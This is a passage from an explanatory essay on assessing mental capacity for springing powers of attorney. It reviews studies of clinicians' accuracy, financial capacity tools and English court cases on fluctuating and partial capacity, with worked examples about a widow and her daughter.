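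Values are harder to assess, because someone with severe anorexia may reason clearly about the danger and still care more about being thin. In a 1995 case about a woman with a personality disorder who refused to eat, the judge treated her acute self-analysis as a reason to doubt that she had made a true choice, so it is hard to see what she could have said to persuade him that she had.

Emotions raise a similar problem. Banner discusses a chronically depressed patient who can discuss surgery for an ovarian tumour but doesn't mind whether she lives. She seems to pass every part of the capacity test, yet many clinicians would hesitate to accept her refusal of surgery.

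The distinction between beliefs and values is hard to apply in these cases. Den Hartogh suggests asking whether a value has lasted. If the widow has been giving money away since she was thirty, her low price for the neighbour is in character. If she began last month, when her other symptoms appeared, it may not be. This test is more respectful than asking whether her values are sensible, but it could hold her to her past values, even though capable people also change theirs. Den Hartogh also warns that an assessor can easily slip from asking what values a person has to asking what values she ought to have.

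Banner doubts that any list of criteria could remove these judgements and wants clinicians to recognise when they are making them. Fogal and Schwan go further and would abandon the concept of capacity in medical ethics, because a risk-sensitive finding of incapacity is only the result of someone weighing the patient's autonomy against her welfare. The daughter cannot abandon the concept while her legal authority depends on it, but she can write down what her mother failed to understand, how sure she is of that, and how bad she thinks each mistake would be. Thomas could then dispute any of the three. If she writes only that her mother "could not weigh the information", he cannot tell where they disagree.

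## How accurately professionals detect incapacity

When the daughter writes down how sure she is that her mother cannot decide about the house, her figure is only as reliable as the assessment behind it, which may be her own impression, a doctor's letter or a memory test score. Researchers have checked judgements like these mainly in hospitals, for patients' capacity to consent to treatment. They have studied decisions about money much less.

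### Whether doctors agree

A certificate of incapacity should not depend on which doctor signs it. *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (Marson, McInturff and colleagues, 1997) tested whether doctors agree. The researchers filmed 45 older people, 16 healthy and 29 with mild Alzheimer's disease, answering standard questions about medical treatment. Five doctors experienced in assessing dementia patients watched the videos separately, without knowing the diagnoses, and judged whether each person was competent to consent.

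The doctors agreed 98% of the time about the healthy people but only 56% of the time about the patients. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when assessors agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For the patients it was 0.14, too low to distinguish from chance. All five doctors had watched the same answers, so the patients' good and bad days cannot explain the disagreement.

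Marson and colleagues (2000), in *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency*, then gave five doctors five specific legal standards for judging competency. The researchers filmed 10 healthy people and 21 patients with Alzheimer's discussing two imaginary illnesses, a tumour and a heart condition. The doctors judged each person under each standard in turn, then gave their own overall opinion. Their overall opinions about the patients agreed 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48.

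Knowing the standards probably helped, but the second study also had different patients, and 11 of the 21 had moderate Alzheimer's, in which incapacity is presumably easier to see.

Agreement also varied with the standard. The doctors agreed most (84%) on whether a patient had made a choice and least (67%) on whether the patient appreciated its consequences. Yet Kane and colleagues found that judges in English courts cite appreciation more than any other reason. According to *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* (2026), doctors still have no standard procedure to follow and can differ widely in what they count as capacity.

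### What hospital staff miss

Marson's doctors knew they were judging capacity, but staff on a busy ward may never consider it. Raymont, Bingley and colleagues, in *Prevalence of mental incapacity in medical inpatients and associated risk factors* (2004), studied 302 consecutive patients with acute illnesses. They counted 72 as incapable without an interview because these patients were unconscious, severely impaired or unable to express a choice. Another 71 refused to take part or could not speak English. The researchers interviewed the remaining 159 and found that about 50 lacked capacity. The clinical teams had recognised the incapacity of only 12 of these patients.

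*Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson, 2011) reviewed 43 studies of adults without severe mental illness. Incapacity affected 2.8% of healthy older people and 26% of medical inpatients. Clinicians recognised it in 42% of the patients who had it.

When clinicians did find incapacity, they were much more reliable. Sessums and colleagues report a positive likelihood ratio of 7.9, meaning that clinicians were 7.9 times as likely to judge an incapable patient incapable as a capable one. Dividing the 42% detection rate by 7.9 suggests that they wrongly judged about 5% of capable patients incapable. This figure is rough because the review pools different studies, but it suggests that clinicians are far more likely to miss incapacity than to find it in a capable patient.

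Failing to detect a hospital patient's incapacity often does little harm, because most patients accept treatment that is good for them, but under a springing power of attorney the same mistake leaves a daughter named as agent unable to act.

*Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) shows that staff tend to miss incapacity when it is not obvious. Of 195 patients on a medical ward in Lausanne, 52 lacked capacity. This was obvious in 38 of them, who were unconscious, could not communicate, or could not recall their own name or date of birth. A senior psychiatrist examined the other 157 patients and found that 14 of them also lacked capacity.

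The researchers compared other assessments of these 157 patients with the psychiatrist's. In the table, sensitivity is the share of incapable patients whom an assessor or test identified as incapable, and specificity is the share of capable patients identified as capable.

| Assessor or test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Junior doctor | 35.7% | 96.5% |
| Nurse | 50.0% | 94.4% |
| Supervising doctor | 57.1% | 96.5% |
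| Majority of these three | 78.6% | 94.3% |
| Silberfeld questionnaire about capacity | 35.7% | 91.6% |
| Mini-Mental State Examination | 57.1% | 88.8% |

The majority view did better than any one person because the three made different mistakes. The psychiatrist found that 11 of the 22 patients they disagreed about lacked capacity, compared with only 3 of the 135 they agreed about. So if Thomas and the widow's doctor disagree, that is a good reason to look more closely before anyone signs.

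The patients' own general practitioners recognised only about 36% of those who were incapable, perhaps because some had not seen the patient recently. The widow's daughter would probably ask a general practitioner for a certificate. The comparison included only 14 incapable patients, though, so one more or one fewer correct answer would change a sensitivity by seven percentage points.

### Tests and questionnaires

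The Mini-Mental State Examination in the table is a short test of memory and other mental functions, scored out of 30. It was not designed to measure capacity, but Sessums and colleagues found that a score below 20 makes incapacity considerably more likely and a score above 24 makes it much less likely. A score from 20 to 24 has almost no effect on the likelihood.

Even a score outside that range can be misleading. In Lausanne, 16 of the 24 patients with scores below the cut-off were able to consent to treatment. One patient who scored 29 was not, because delusions had led the patient to refuse tests on a breast tumour.

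Tools designed to assess capacity do better than unaided clinicians. Sessums and colleagues compared nine and recommended the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, a structured set of questions about the treatment decision the patient faces. It is free and comes with training. Its published likelihood ratios imply that it identifies about 81% of incapable patients and wrongly flags about 10% of capable ones. That is nearly twice as many incapable patients as unaided clinicians identify, but also roughly twice as many capable patients wrongly flagged. Another tool, the Hopkins Competency Assessment Test, had a very high likelihood ratio of 54, but the margin of error ran from 3.5 to 846.

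*Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR* (Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh, 2025) reports that only 4% of psychiatrists use instruments like the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, which tests the four abilities. It also reports that assessors tend to underestimate capacity in people with Alzheimer's and overestimate it in people with mild cognitive impairment. The diagnosis may be influencing assessors, who should be looking at what the person can do.

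Karneboge and colleagues asked 21 experts what a patient should understand before taking the new antibody drugs for Alzheimer's. After two rounds, the experts agreed on 85% of the proposed facts about the treatment, 90% of the benefits and 88% of the risks. A list like this stops one assessor from demanding more knowledge than another. The widow's daughter could list the main facts about the house sale before questioning her mother, though nobody could write a list for every decision her mother might make.

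Written records are often poor even where a statute defines the test. Brown, Tulloch and colleagues (2013), in *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, searched the notes of 17,744 admissions in south-east London between 2006 and 2010. Staff had recorded a capacity assessment in 9.8% of admissions, and only 14.7% of those assessments explicitly used the criteria in the Mental Capacity Act. That share rose from 11.5% before the Act came into force to 15.5% afterwards, but the difference could be due to chance. Some staff may have applied the criteria without writing them down, which a later reader could not tell from the notes.

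Courts may struggle to notice when a doctor's certificate is weak. Björkstén, Fälldin and Ulfvarson (2014), in *Custodian for elderly with memory impairment in Sweden*, examined 260 statements that doctors gave to a court about older people and found that the statements varied in quality. They believe that many doctors do not know how to assess capacity and that most judges know little about medicine.

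### Why the same certificate can mean different things

Suppose a team as accurate as the majority in Lausanne, with a sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 94.3%, assesses 1,000 healthy older people and 1,000 hospital patients. At the rates of incapacity reported by Sessums and colleagues, 28 of the healthy people and 260 of the patients lack capacity.

Among the 1,000 healthy people, 28 lack capacity, and the team correctly identifies 22 of them (78.6%). It also wrongly finds 55 of the 972 capable people (5.7%) incapable, so only 22 of its 77 findings of incapacity are right.

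| | 1,000 healthy older people | 1,000 hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| People who lack capacity | 28 | 260 |
| Correctly found incapable | 22 | 204 |
| Wrongly found incapable | 55 | 42 |
| Incapable people missed | 6 | 56 |
| Findings of incapacity that are right | 28% | 83% |

The team has the same error rates in both groups, but the healthy group has so many capable people that even a small error rate produces more wrong findings of incapacity than right ones. On its own, a certificate of incapacity from this team would meet the English standard of "more likely than not" for a typical hospital patient but not for a typical healthy person.

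The widow may not be typical of either group. If she has begun to lose track of her bills, perhaps 10% of people like her lack capacity for the decision, and the team's finding would be right about 60% of the time. The doctor therefore needs to know why the daughter asked for the assessment, but should not simply adopt her suspicions and present them as a medical finding.

If two teams made unrelated mistakes and both found the same healthy person incapable, the chance that they were right would rise from 28% with one opinion to about 85% with two. In practice, mistakes are usually related. If the widow is deaf and misses half the questions, two doctors may both think she is confused. Wisconsin requires two clinicians to examine the patient, which protects her best when the second does not start from the first one's notes.

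These calculations assume that the team is as accurate with healthy people as it was with the Lausanne patients. It might do better, since healthy people are often easy to judge, as Marson's doctors found. But the base rate would still have an effect, which is a reason not to test every older person who signs a cheque.

### Capacity to manage money

Most springing powers concern property, and someone who can discuss an operation may still pay the same bill twice. Marson's work also shaped the measurement of financial capacity. *Can Changes in Financial Performance Be Used in the Diagnosis* (2024) describes his model, which covers specific skills, broad areas of activity and overall ability. The Financial Capacity Instrument follows this model and tests whether someone can handle cash, pay bills, use a chequebook, read a bank statement, make financial decisions and say what they own.

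A shorter version includes tasks such as calculating a tip, defining debt and spotting a fraudulent letter. *Objective Assessment of Financial Decision-Making With a Simulated Online Money Management Task* (2026) criticises it for covering many skills without exploring any fully. That breadth suits section 109 of the American Act, which concerns whether the principal can manage her property in general. It is less suitable for deciding whether she understands the neighbour's offer.

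Another tool, the Lichtenberg Financial Decision Rating Scale, assesses a particular decision. *Conceptual and empirical approaches to financial decision making* (2017) reports a test of the scale on 200 older people who were making, or had recently made, a significant financial decision. Cognitive ability predicted how risky the scale rated their decision-making, but skill at managing money did not. So the widow's skill with her accounts may not show how well she understands the house sale, which supports judging the two separately. But the study only compared scores with other scores, so it does not show that people with bad scores go on to lose money.

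*First, Money Woes. 6 Years Later, Dementia*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes a study that linked the medical and credit records of more than 81,000 people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Those who were later diagnosed with dementia began to miss bill payments about six years before the diagnosis. About two and a half years before it, their credit scores became more likely to fall to levels that lenders consider risky.

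Six years before diagnosis, about 8% of the people who went on to develop dementia missed payments, compared with about 7% of similar people who did not develop it. A missed payment was therefore only about 1.1 times as common in the first group, which makes it nearly useless as evidence that a particular person will develop dementia. The study also tracked diagnoses, which are a poor guide to capacity. An unpaid gas bill is a reason for the widow's daughter to talk to her mother and perhaps set up a direct debit.

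The widow's own view of her abilities also deserves some weight. Binghamton University reports on an analysis of 2,800 older adults who rated their ability to do things such as pay bills and make change, and then performed financial tasks. Their ratings predicted their performance surprisingly well. However, this result covers older adults in general, and dementia can impair people's insight into their own abilities.

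Researchers have not settled on a common measure. *Bridging the Gap Between Cognitive Health and Financial Capacity in Older Adults* (King McLaughlin, Taeckens and colleagues, 2019) found 22 instruments in 39 studies, which makes the results hard to combine. The 2026 protocol proposes a simulated online account as a more realistic test, but the researchers are trying it on cognitively healthy people first. For now, a bank cannot use any of these instruments to predict with much confidence that a particular customer is about to mismanage her money.

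### What judges rely on

Judges hear more evidence than family doctors do, and they see the hardest cases. *Taking capacity seriously?* (Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues, 2019) analysed 40 published disputes from the first ten years of England's Court of Protection. Judges found that the person lacked capacity in 22 cases, had it in 13, and had it for only some of the disputed decisions in five.

Independent experts gave evidence in 35 of the cases, and in 15 of those the experts or other professionals disagreed. These cases were all disputes, so professionals probably agree more often elsewhere. In the other 20 cases, the judge accepted the professionals' shared view 16 times. In the remaining four, the judge rejected it and found that the person had capacity.

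One of the four concerned Z, a young woman with a learning disability and autism, whom an expert had found incapable of deciding where to live. After hearing from her in court, the judge thought the answers quoted in the expert's report could just as easily show naivety, immaturity or embarrassment.

In 23 cases the judge found incapacity and named at least one of the inabilities listed in the Act. Judges cited an inability to use or weigh information in 21 of these cases, and cited no other inability in seven. They cited an inability to understand in 15, but alone in only two. No judge relied solely on a failure to retain information, and none cited an inability to communicate. The disputes therefore centre on the broadest item in the list, which the assessor's own values can most easily influence. The judges' reasons are also hard to classify. When two members of Kane's team independently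 sorted 138 passages into nine kinds of reason, their kappa was 0.63, which is substantial but far from perfect agreement.

Judges have become more careful to ask whether a person's impairment caused their inability to decide. They considered this in 4 of 15 cases before 2013 and in 17 of 25 from 2013 onwards. Early in 2013, the Court of Appeal had insisted on this causal link in the case of a woman with mild learning difficulties who wanted to live with her husband when he left prison. Ruck Keene and colleagues take the change as a sign that the courts can learn, but they found no similar improvement in how often judges asked whether the person had received enough help to decide. Judges asked this in 23 of the 40 cases.

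### Whether the assessor believes the person

Assessors depend heavily on what the person tells them, so they must decide whether to believe it. In *The relationship between capacity and credibility* (2025), Ruby Reed-Berendt and Agomoni Ganguli-Mitra argue that stereotypes about disability, gender or race can make the person seem less believable from the start. Assessors may also compare the person's answers with their own idea of how a normal person reasons.

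Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra give the example of Anna, a 46-year-old woman with diabetes, a mild learning disability and a suspected personality disorder. She wanted to leave a care home and had written her own plan for the support she would need. A psychiatrist considered the plan impossible and found that she lacked capacity, partly because she was rigid and would not take other people's views into account. Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra think the psychiatrist had stopped treating her as a credible source about her own life.

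A finding of incapacity then lowers her credibility further. Others may still ask what she wants, but they treat her answer as information for their own decision. This argument is conceptual, and nobody has measured the size of the effect. If it is right, a wrongful override is hard to correct, because her insistence that the assessor made a mistake may seem to confirm that she lacks insight. If the judge in Z's case had relied only on the written report, Z's own explanation might not have counted.

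### No gold standard

Researchers need a standard to judge whether an assessor missed a case. Medicine often has a gold standard, such as a biopsy for cancer, but capacity has none. Researchers can base a cut-off on healthy people's scores, but *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer’s Disease in Providing Informed Consent* calls such cut-offs arbitrary and instead uses the judgement of three experts as a provisional standard. The standard in Lausanne was one psychiatrist's judgement.

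Expert judgement is a reasonable benchmark, but Marson and colleagues concluded in 1997 that doctors' judgement was not a gold standard for patients with dementia. A sensitivity of 78.6% therefore means only that the Lausanne team agreed with the psychiatrist about 11 of the 14 patients she found incapable. She may have been wrong about some of the 14, and a nurse who judged one of those patients capable would then have been right.

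*Project DECIDE II*, a trial whose protocol appeared in October 2025, will compare capacity assessments by dementia care managers with those by expert physicians and psychotherapists. If they agree, families could get an assessment from someone easier to reach than a specialist. But studies of agreement cannot fully show how accurate assessments are, because people with similar training can agree and all be wrong.

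The lack of a gold standard matters least in clear cases. An unconscious patient obviously cannot decide, and the doctors in Marson's study almost always agreed about healthy people. If a stroke leaves the widow unable to recall her own name, her daughter can rely on almost any doctor's certificate of incapacity. But if the widow has mild dementia, another doctor who heard the same answers might well have found her capable, so her daughter cannot rely on one doctor's certificate.

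## Capacity that fluctuates or covers only some decisions

A certificate of incapacity can become out of date within days. Suppose the widow catches pneumonia and develops delirium, a sudden confusion caused by physical illness. She mistakes her daughter for a nurse and does not know what a bank is, so any doctor would certify that she cannot manage her property. A week later the infection has cleared and she is well enough to ask why nobody has paid the gas bill. If she signed a simple springing power, her daughter still has authority over all her money, even though the illness that triggered it is over.

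Lawyers say a person has fluctuating capacity when they can make the same kind of decision at some times but not at others. Someone with dementia may follow a conversation about money in the morning and lose the thread by evening. A man with bipolar disorder may look after his savings for two years, then give most of them away during a fortnight of mania. A one-time trigger for the agent's authority suits a severe stroke from which the person will not recover. With fluctuating conditions, it will be wrong much of the time, either giving the agent authority when the person can decide or withholding it when they can't.

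### Waiting, or judging each decision afresh

It is often best to wait. The official code of practice for England's 2005 Act advises putting a decision off, if possible, until the person can make it, as the barrister David Lock notes in *Fluctuating capacity, the “longitudinal approach” and practical dilemmas*. A house sale can nearly always wait for a delirium to clear. But some decisions are urgent, and some people's good periods are too rare or too short to rely on. Waiting can also be abused, because a daughter who can choose when to ask can keep asking until she gets the answer she wants.

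If the decision can't wait, someone can assess the person's capacity each time. *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM* (Newton, 2019) describes a case in which this went badly. CDM was a 64-year-old woman with a personality disorder and unstable diabetes, and she had already lost part of a leg to the diabetes. Strong emotions could stop her from weighing information, and very high or low blood sugar could make her confused. In October 2018, staff at her care home called an ambulance, but the crew left without her because they judged that she had the capacity to refuse. By the next day she had been vomiting for two days and was barely responsive.

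Earlier that year another judge, Cohen, had found that CDM's capacity to manage her diabetes fluctuated. In his view she had capacity when she made appropriate decisions and lacked it when her decisions were "manifestly inappropriate". This gave the staff a rule they could apply, but it was close to the outcome approach that the 2005 Act rejects, because they would respect her refusals unless they thought them too dangerous.

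Suppose the widow faces six financial decisions in a month, and two of them come up in bad spells when she cannot make them. Under a standing certificate, her daughter makes all six, including four the widow could have made herself. With no trigger, the widow makes all six, including the two she does not understand. If the daughter instead assesses her mother's capacity for each decision and is right 80% of the time, she will misjudge it 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 times on average.

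| Rule | Wrongful overrides | Missed incapacity | New assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing certificate | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| No trigger | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fresh assessment each time | 0.8 | 0.4 | 6 |

Fresh assessments produce the fewest mistakes, but they don't always do the least harm. If *W* is again the harm of one wrongful override and *M* the harm of one missed incapacity, the total harm is 4*W* with the certificate, 2*M* with no trigger, and 0.8*W* + 0.4*M* with fresh assessments. Fresh assessments are best when *M* is more than half of *W* but less than eight times *W*. If the decisions are all about gifts of £10, letting the widow make every one does the least harm. If any mistake could lose her the house, the certificate does the least harm, even though it wrongly overrides her four times.

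The 80% may also be too high. If the daughter erred at the rates that Sessums and colleagues' review implies for clinicians, she would make about 1.4 mistakes, nearly all of them failures to detect incapacity. The widow would also have to answer six rounds of questions in a month, which she might find more humiliating than a certificate.

Combining the two approaches works better than either alone. If five of the six decisions can wait for a morning when the widow is plainly well, her daughter needs to assess her only once and can expect 0.2 mistakes. This requires good periods to be easy to recognise, and in CDM's case they were not. A psychologist who assessed CDM said that nobody could list the signs that she had lost control of her emotions, because she sometimes looked calm even then.

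### Taking a long view

When CDM's case came back to court in 2019, the judge, Newton, asked a different question, which was whether managing diabetes is one large decision or many small ones. The psychologist argued that it is one, because each choice depends on the others. Whether CDM should eat a carrot, for example, depended on what she had already eaten that day and what she would eat next. CDM might handle nine choices out of ten and still be unable to keep herself alive.

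As a compromise, CDM's lawyers proposed judging her capacity separately for diet, blood tests, ordinary treatment and life-saving treatment. Newton rejected this, holding that managing her diabetes was "a global decision" and that she lacked the capacity to make it. He accepted that she might sometimes be capable of making one of the smaller choices, but thought this no longer mattered once the decision covered all of her diabetes care.

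In the same year, another judge, Sir Mark Hedley, reached a similar result by different reasoning. Cheshire West v PWK concerned a young man who could often make decisions when relaxed but not when anxious, and many things made him anxious. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity* quotes Hedley's distinction between isolated decisions, such as making a will or a power of attorney, and continuing ones, such as managing one's own affairs. A person needs capacity for an isolated decision only on the day they make it, but managing one's affairs can require an urgent decision at any moment. Hedley therefore considered the young man's abilities over time, which lawyers call a "longitudinal" view, and found that he lacked capacity.

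The widow might therefore validly sign a new power of attorney on a good morning even though she can no longer manage her finances from week to week.

Hedley acknowledged that the long view starts from incapacity, but he added two protections. The closer a person is to having capacity when a decision is made, the more weight their wishes should carry. And because they may regain capacity, others should not make irreversible decisions for them. If the widow might recover, selling her house would be hard to reconcile with the second protection.

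Judges have since chosen to assess capacity over longer periods mainly because carers could not work with finer assessments. In a 2023 case about PG, a 34-year-old woman with autism and an intellectual disability, the judge, Lieven, thought care workers would find it almost impossible to judge PG's capacity from moment to moment. They might reach different answers depending on how much of an episode each had seen. Lieven declared that PG lacked capacity to decide about her care and her contact with others, but told the workers to interfere as little as they safely could.

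Lock objects that the long view is incompatible with the 2005 Act, which presumes that people have capacity. The long view reverses that presumption for someone who everyone agrees sometimes has capacity. The Act's test is also whether an impairment prevents a person from deciding at the time the decision arises, and it protects carers only if they have taken reasonable steps to find out whether it does. Consulting people about a decision they could make themselves is not enough.

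Lock also concedes that following the Act closely can create a problem for people who stay calm and capable only while others restrict where they go and whom they see. Because these people have capacity, the Act gives nobody the power to impose the restrictions, but if the restrictions end, these people lose capacity again. He suggests the High Court could use its separate power to protect vulnerable adults who have capacity. That would be more candid than declaring a capable person incapable, but it would also let judges restrict people who pass the legal test for capacity.

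Lock has the better argument on the statute. In practice, the long view works as a standing certificate, and it would wrongly override four of the widow's six decisions. The long view is easiest to defend when decisions depend on one another, come up constantly and can't wait, as CDM's decisions about diabetes did. Most of the widow's financial decisions are different. For example, she can write a birthday cheque this week whether or not she understood last week's gas bill. Her investment decisions may be more like CDM's, because whether it makes sense to sell one holding depends on the others.

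### Arranging the answer in advance

A court can also decide beforehand what should happen if someone loses capacity. In Wakefield v DN, another 2019 case that Lock discusses, Mr Justice Cobb declared that a man known as DN could make his own decisions about his home and care except during a "meltdown", a state of extreme anxiety. A care plan listed what triggered the meltdowns. Staff could follow the plan if they reasonably believed DN was having a meltdown, and his own decisions counted again once he was calm.

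Such orders raise a harder problem when they go against the person's wishes. In August 2019, two London hospital trusts asked Mr Justice Hayden for an order about R, a pregnant woman with bipolar disorder who had stopped taking her antipsychotic medication. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Contingencies, capacity and Caesarean sections*, all her doctors agreed she could make decisions about the birth, but thought she would probably lose that capacity in labour. She had reportedly told staff that a caesarean section was "the last thing she would want".

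Hayden declared that if R lost capacity, the doctors could lawfully follow a care plan that included a caesarean. The order would have no effect while she could still decide. He reasoned that many women change their minds about a birth plan during a difficult labour, and that R would lose the chance to do so if she lost capacity. He also thought it reasonable to conclude that she wanted a safe birth and a healthy baby.

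In September R gave birth naturally and cooperated with staff throughout. Nobody needed to use the order, and Hayden acknowledged that R had been right about her own body. The conditional order was better than declaring R incapable in August because it left decisions to her while she could still make them. One uneventful birth does not show that the doctors had misjudged the risk.

Conditional orders work only when people can tell that the condition has occurred. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Anticipating the reasonableness of responses* describes a 2025 case about AW, an autistic 18-year-old with severe trauma. A psychiatrist thought an order could work if her carers had clear criteria and training. The judge, Henke, refused to make one because the evidence did not identify clearly enough when AW would lose capacity. Her carers could instead rely on the 2005 Act's ordinary protection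 for people who reasonably believe that someone lacks capacity and act in that person's best interests. Other judges have been more willing to make conditional orders. LexisNexis's *Fluctuating capacity* (2025) reports that the court did so in a 2024 case about a deaf man known as KZ.

R's preference might have counted for more if she had put it in a valid advance decision, in which a capable adult refuses a treatment before losing capacity. Hayden said that such a decision would have bound the court. The person has to specify the circumstances in which it applies and sign it in front of a witness. In his view, someone who does this has knowingly given up the right to change her mind after losing capacity. R's remark to staff was not precise enough, since she might have been willing to risk her own life to avoid a caesarean but not her baby's.

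An English advance decision can only refuse treatment. Dutch law also lets psychiatric patients, while they are well, agree in advance to compulsory treatment during a relapse, and the agreement binds them even if they object at the time. A patient who knows from experience that mania feels like good health might want to rely on his own earlier judgement rather than a stranger's assessment during the relapse.

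The difficulty is the early part of an episode, when he may be sleeping badly and spending more but still have capacity. Starting the arrangement then would override a man who has capacity and has changed his mind, but if it starts only once he clearly lacks capacity, the money may be gone. A milder solution for money is to arrange for his bank to hold any payment over £1,000 for three days whenever his sister asks. This may protect his savings if he is manic, and would only delay the payment if he is well.

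### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

Authority that can end as well as begin may pass back and forth too often. Suppose the widow's daughter takes over the bank account whenever she is more than 70% sure that her mother cannot manage it, and gives it back whenever she is less sure. Her estimate will move a little from week to week, even if her mother's condition doesn't change, because she sees different things each time. If her estimate stays near 70%, control of the account would change hands almost every week, and bills could go unpaid because each woman thinks the other is paying them.

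The remedy is two thresholds, like those of a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. The daughter could take over when she is more than 70% sure and hand back control only when less than 50% sure.

| Week | Daughter's estimate that her mother cannot manage | In charge with one threshold (70%) | In charge with two (start above 70%, stop below 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | Mother | Mother |
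| 2 | 72% | Daughter | Daughter |
| 3 | 68% | Mother | Daughter |
| 4 | 74% | Daughter | Daughter |
| 5 | 66% | Mother | Daughter |
| 6 | 71% | Daughter | Daughter |
| 7 | 58% | Mother | Daughter |
| 8 | 45% | Mother | Mother |

Using two thresholds instead of one cuts the number of times control changes hands in eight weeks from six to two, but it puts the daughter in charge for six weeks instead of three. If her estimates are accurate, her mother will on average have been capable in about one of the three extra weeks, and so will have been wrongly overridden for that week.

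A wider gap between the thresholds reduces switching further but has greater drawbacks. If the daughter refused to hand back control until she was less than 20% sure that her mother lacked capacity, her mother would have to prove her recovery far more convincingly than the daughter had to prove the decline. English law would not allow this for a decision the mother is probably able to make, because anyone who wants to override her must show that incapacity is more likely than not. So in England the lower threshold cannot fall below 50%. The daughter can widen the gap only by raising the upper threshold, which leaves her mother unprotected for longer at the start.

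Switching can be damaging even when a court controls it. The Court of Protection's *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS & Anor* (2025) concerns a young woman with an intellectual disability, whom the judgment calls Stitch. In June 2023, after years of proceedings, the professionals and the judge accepted that she could make many of her own decisions, and her carers relaxed their restrictions. Within eight days the council had begun to doubt her capacity. That summer Stitch sent naked pictures of herself to strangers, and a man once came to her home after she had posted her address online. The council restored the restrictions in August but did not return to court until May 2024.

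Cobb, the judge who had made the conditional order about DN, assessed Stitch's capacity to decide about her home, her care and her contact with her mother over time rather than at each moment. He did so "with reservations", because at times she seemed capable. But her needs could overwhelm her without warning, and he thought that following a conditional order would burden staff too much. He also required a new support plan, with her input, and an explanation whenever it did not follow her wishes. This is close to setting a low threshold for others to start deciding for her and a very high one for them to stop. Her legal status no longer switches back and forth, but she may have to wait for a court before any of her capable periods count in law.

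### Decisions that depend on each other

Partial capacity means that someone can make some decisions but not others at the same time. In principle, an agent then takes over only the decisions the principal cannot make. Portuguese courts, for example, specify the acts for which an adult needs someone to assist or replace them, according to *Healthcare decision-making capacity in old age* (Amaral, Simões and colleagues, 2022). But one decision can remove options from another. Suppose the widow can decide to go on living at home but cannot understand how much care she would need there, so her daughter decides about care. If the daughter chooses a type of care that only a nursing home provides, the widow cannot stay at home, even though she still has the right to choose where she lives.

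The Court of Appeal considered how to assess capacity when a finding that someone cannot make one decision would contradict a finding that they can make another, in *B v A Local Authority* (Etherton, King and Leggatt, 2019). Findings about residence, care and contact with other people are especially likely to conflict, since a home comes with particular carers and housemates.

One solution is to treat connected decisions as one. In Stitch's case, Cobb considered residence and care together because any home she was offered also had to meet her care needs. Stitch thought that "living independently" meant moving to another property and keeping her staff day and night. The danger is that a person who lacks capacity for one part of the combined decision will be found to lack it for the whole, and almost any two decisions about a person's life are connected in some way.

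It is usually better to keep the decisions separate and treat the link between them as information the person has to understand. The widow could then choose where to live without having to plan her own care, as long as she understood that carers could visit her at home three times a day and that nobody would be there at night. If she still wanted to stay, her daughter would have to arrange the care around her choice.

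Courts don't always agree on which decisions are linked. The *Mental Capacity Report* (2026), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, describes the case of AC, a 20-year-old woman with a learning disability whose family was facing prosecution over her marriage in Pakistan. The High Court judge, Hayden, held that the test for capacity to marry should be simple, requiring a person to understand that marriage is an agreement that changes her status and is meant to last. But he also held that nobody can have capacity to marry without capacity to engage in sexual relations. Another High Court judge had ruled the opposite in 2021, reasoning that some marriages do not involve sex. The barristers think an appeal court should settle the point.

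A similar question arises when someone goes to court about a decision they lack the capacity to make. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report March 2026 Practice and Procedure* (2026) describes a 2025 Welsh case in which the judge called it "entirely illogical" that a person could have capacity for the lawsuit but not for its subject, yet accepted that the law allows such a finding. The idea is less illogical than it looks, because the widow might not understand a house sale but still understand that she wants a lawyer to stop it, and be able to tell the lawyer why.

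### Good answers and bad decisions

Some people seem capable in an interview but cannot act on what they said. A common reason is damage to the front of the brain, which can impair executive functioning, which is the ability to plan, resist impulses and use what one knows. Suppose a stroke has affected the widow in this way. She correctly tells a doctor that strangers who ask for money over the phone are usually thieves, but when a stranger calls that afternoon, she sends him £500.

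The widow understands the danger but cannot "use or weigh" it when the phone rings. The UK Supreme Court has confirmed that understanding alone may not be enough for capacity, according to Community Care Inform's *A recap on completing mental capacity assessments and reports in practice*.

An interview is a poor way to detect this. Stitch had been through so many assessments that she had learned words such as "risk" and "vulnerability", and one social worker said she could "talk the talk". When another pressed her, she could not explain why she was vulnerable or what made a particular action risky. Cobb criticised a psychiatrist for relying largely on two video meetings with her and barely comparing her answers with what others had seen. He endorsed an earlier judge's advice that experts should routinely check their conclusions against how a person functions day to day and, if possible, talk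 to people who know them well.

Good everyday decisions can also mislead an assessor. Stitch made good decisions while staff controlled her phone and went out with her, so her lawyer argued that she had capacity as long as a compulsory support plan was in place. Cobb rejected this because someone who can make a decision only under forced restrictions is not making it for herself. He distinguished such restrictions from the help that the Act requires before anyone is found incapable. If the widow asks her daughter to sit beside her while she pays the bills, and then pays them sensibly, she has capacity with help. If she pays them sensibly only because her daughter has confiscated her bank card and hands it over once a week, that is much weaker evidence of capacity.

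Using behaviour as evidence brings back the risk of judging people by their choices, since many capable people resolve to save money and then spend it. The daughter needs to find out whether her mother could have acted on what she knew. She might show her mother the bank statement and ask what happened. If her mother says, "I knew he was probably lying, but he's the only person who rings me", she has given a reason. If she is astonished by the payment and promises never to do it again, but pays him again the next day, and this goes on for weeks, the stroke is a more likely explanation than a choice.

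This evidence takes weeks to collect, so a doctor who sees the widow once will not have it. A trigger that depends on one examination is therefore likely to miss this kind of incapacity. Thomas, who reads her bank statements every month, may notice it first.

### When the principal recovers

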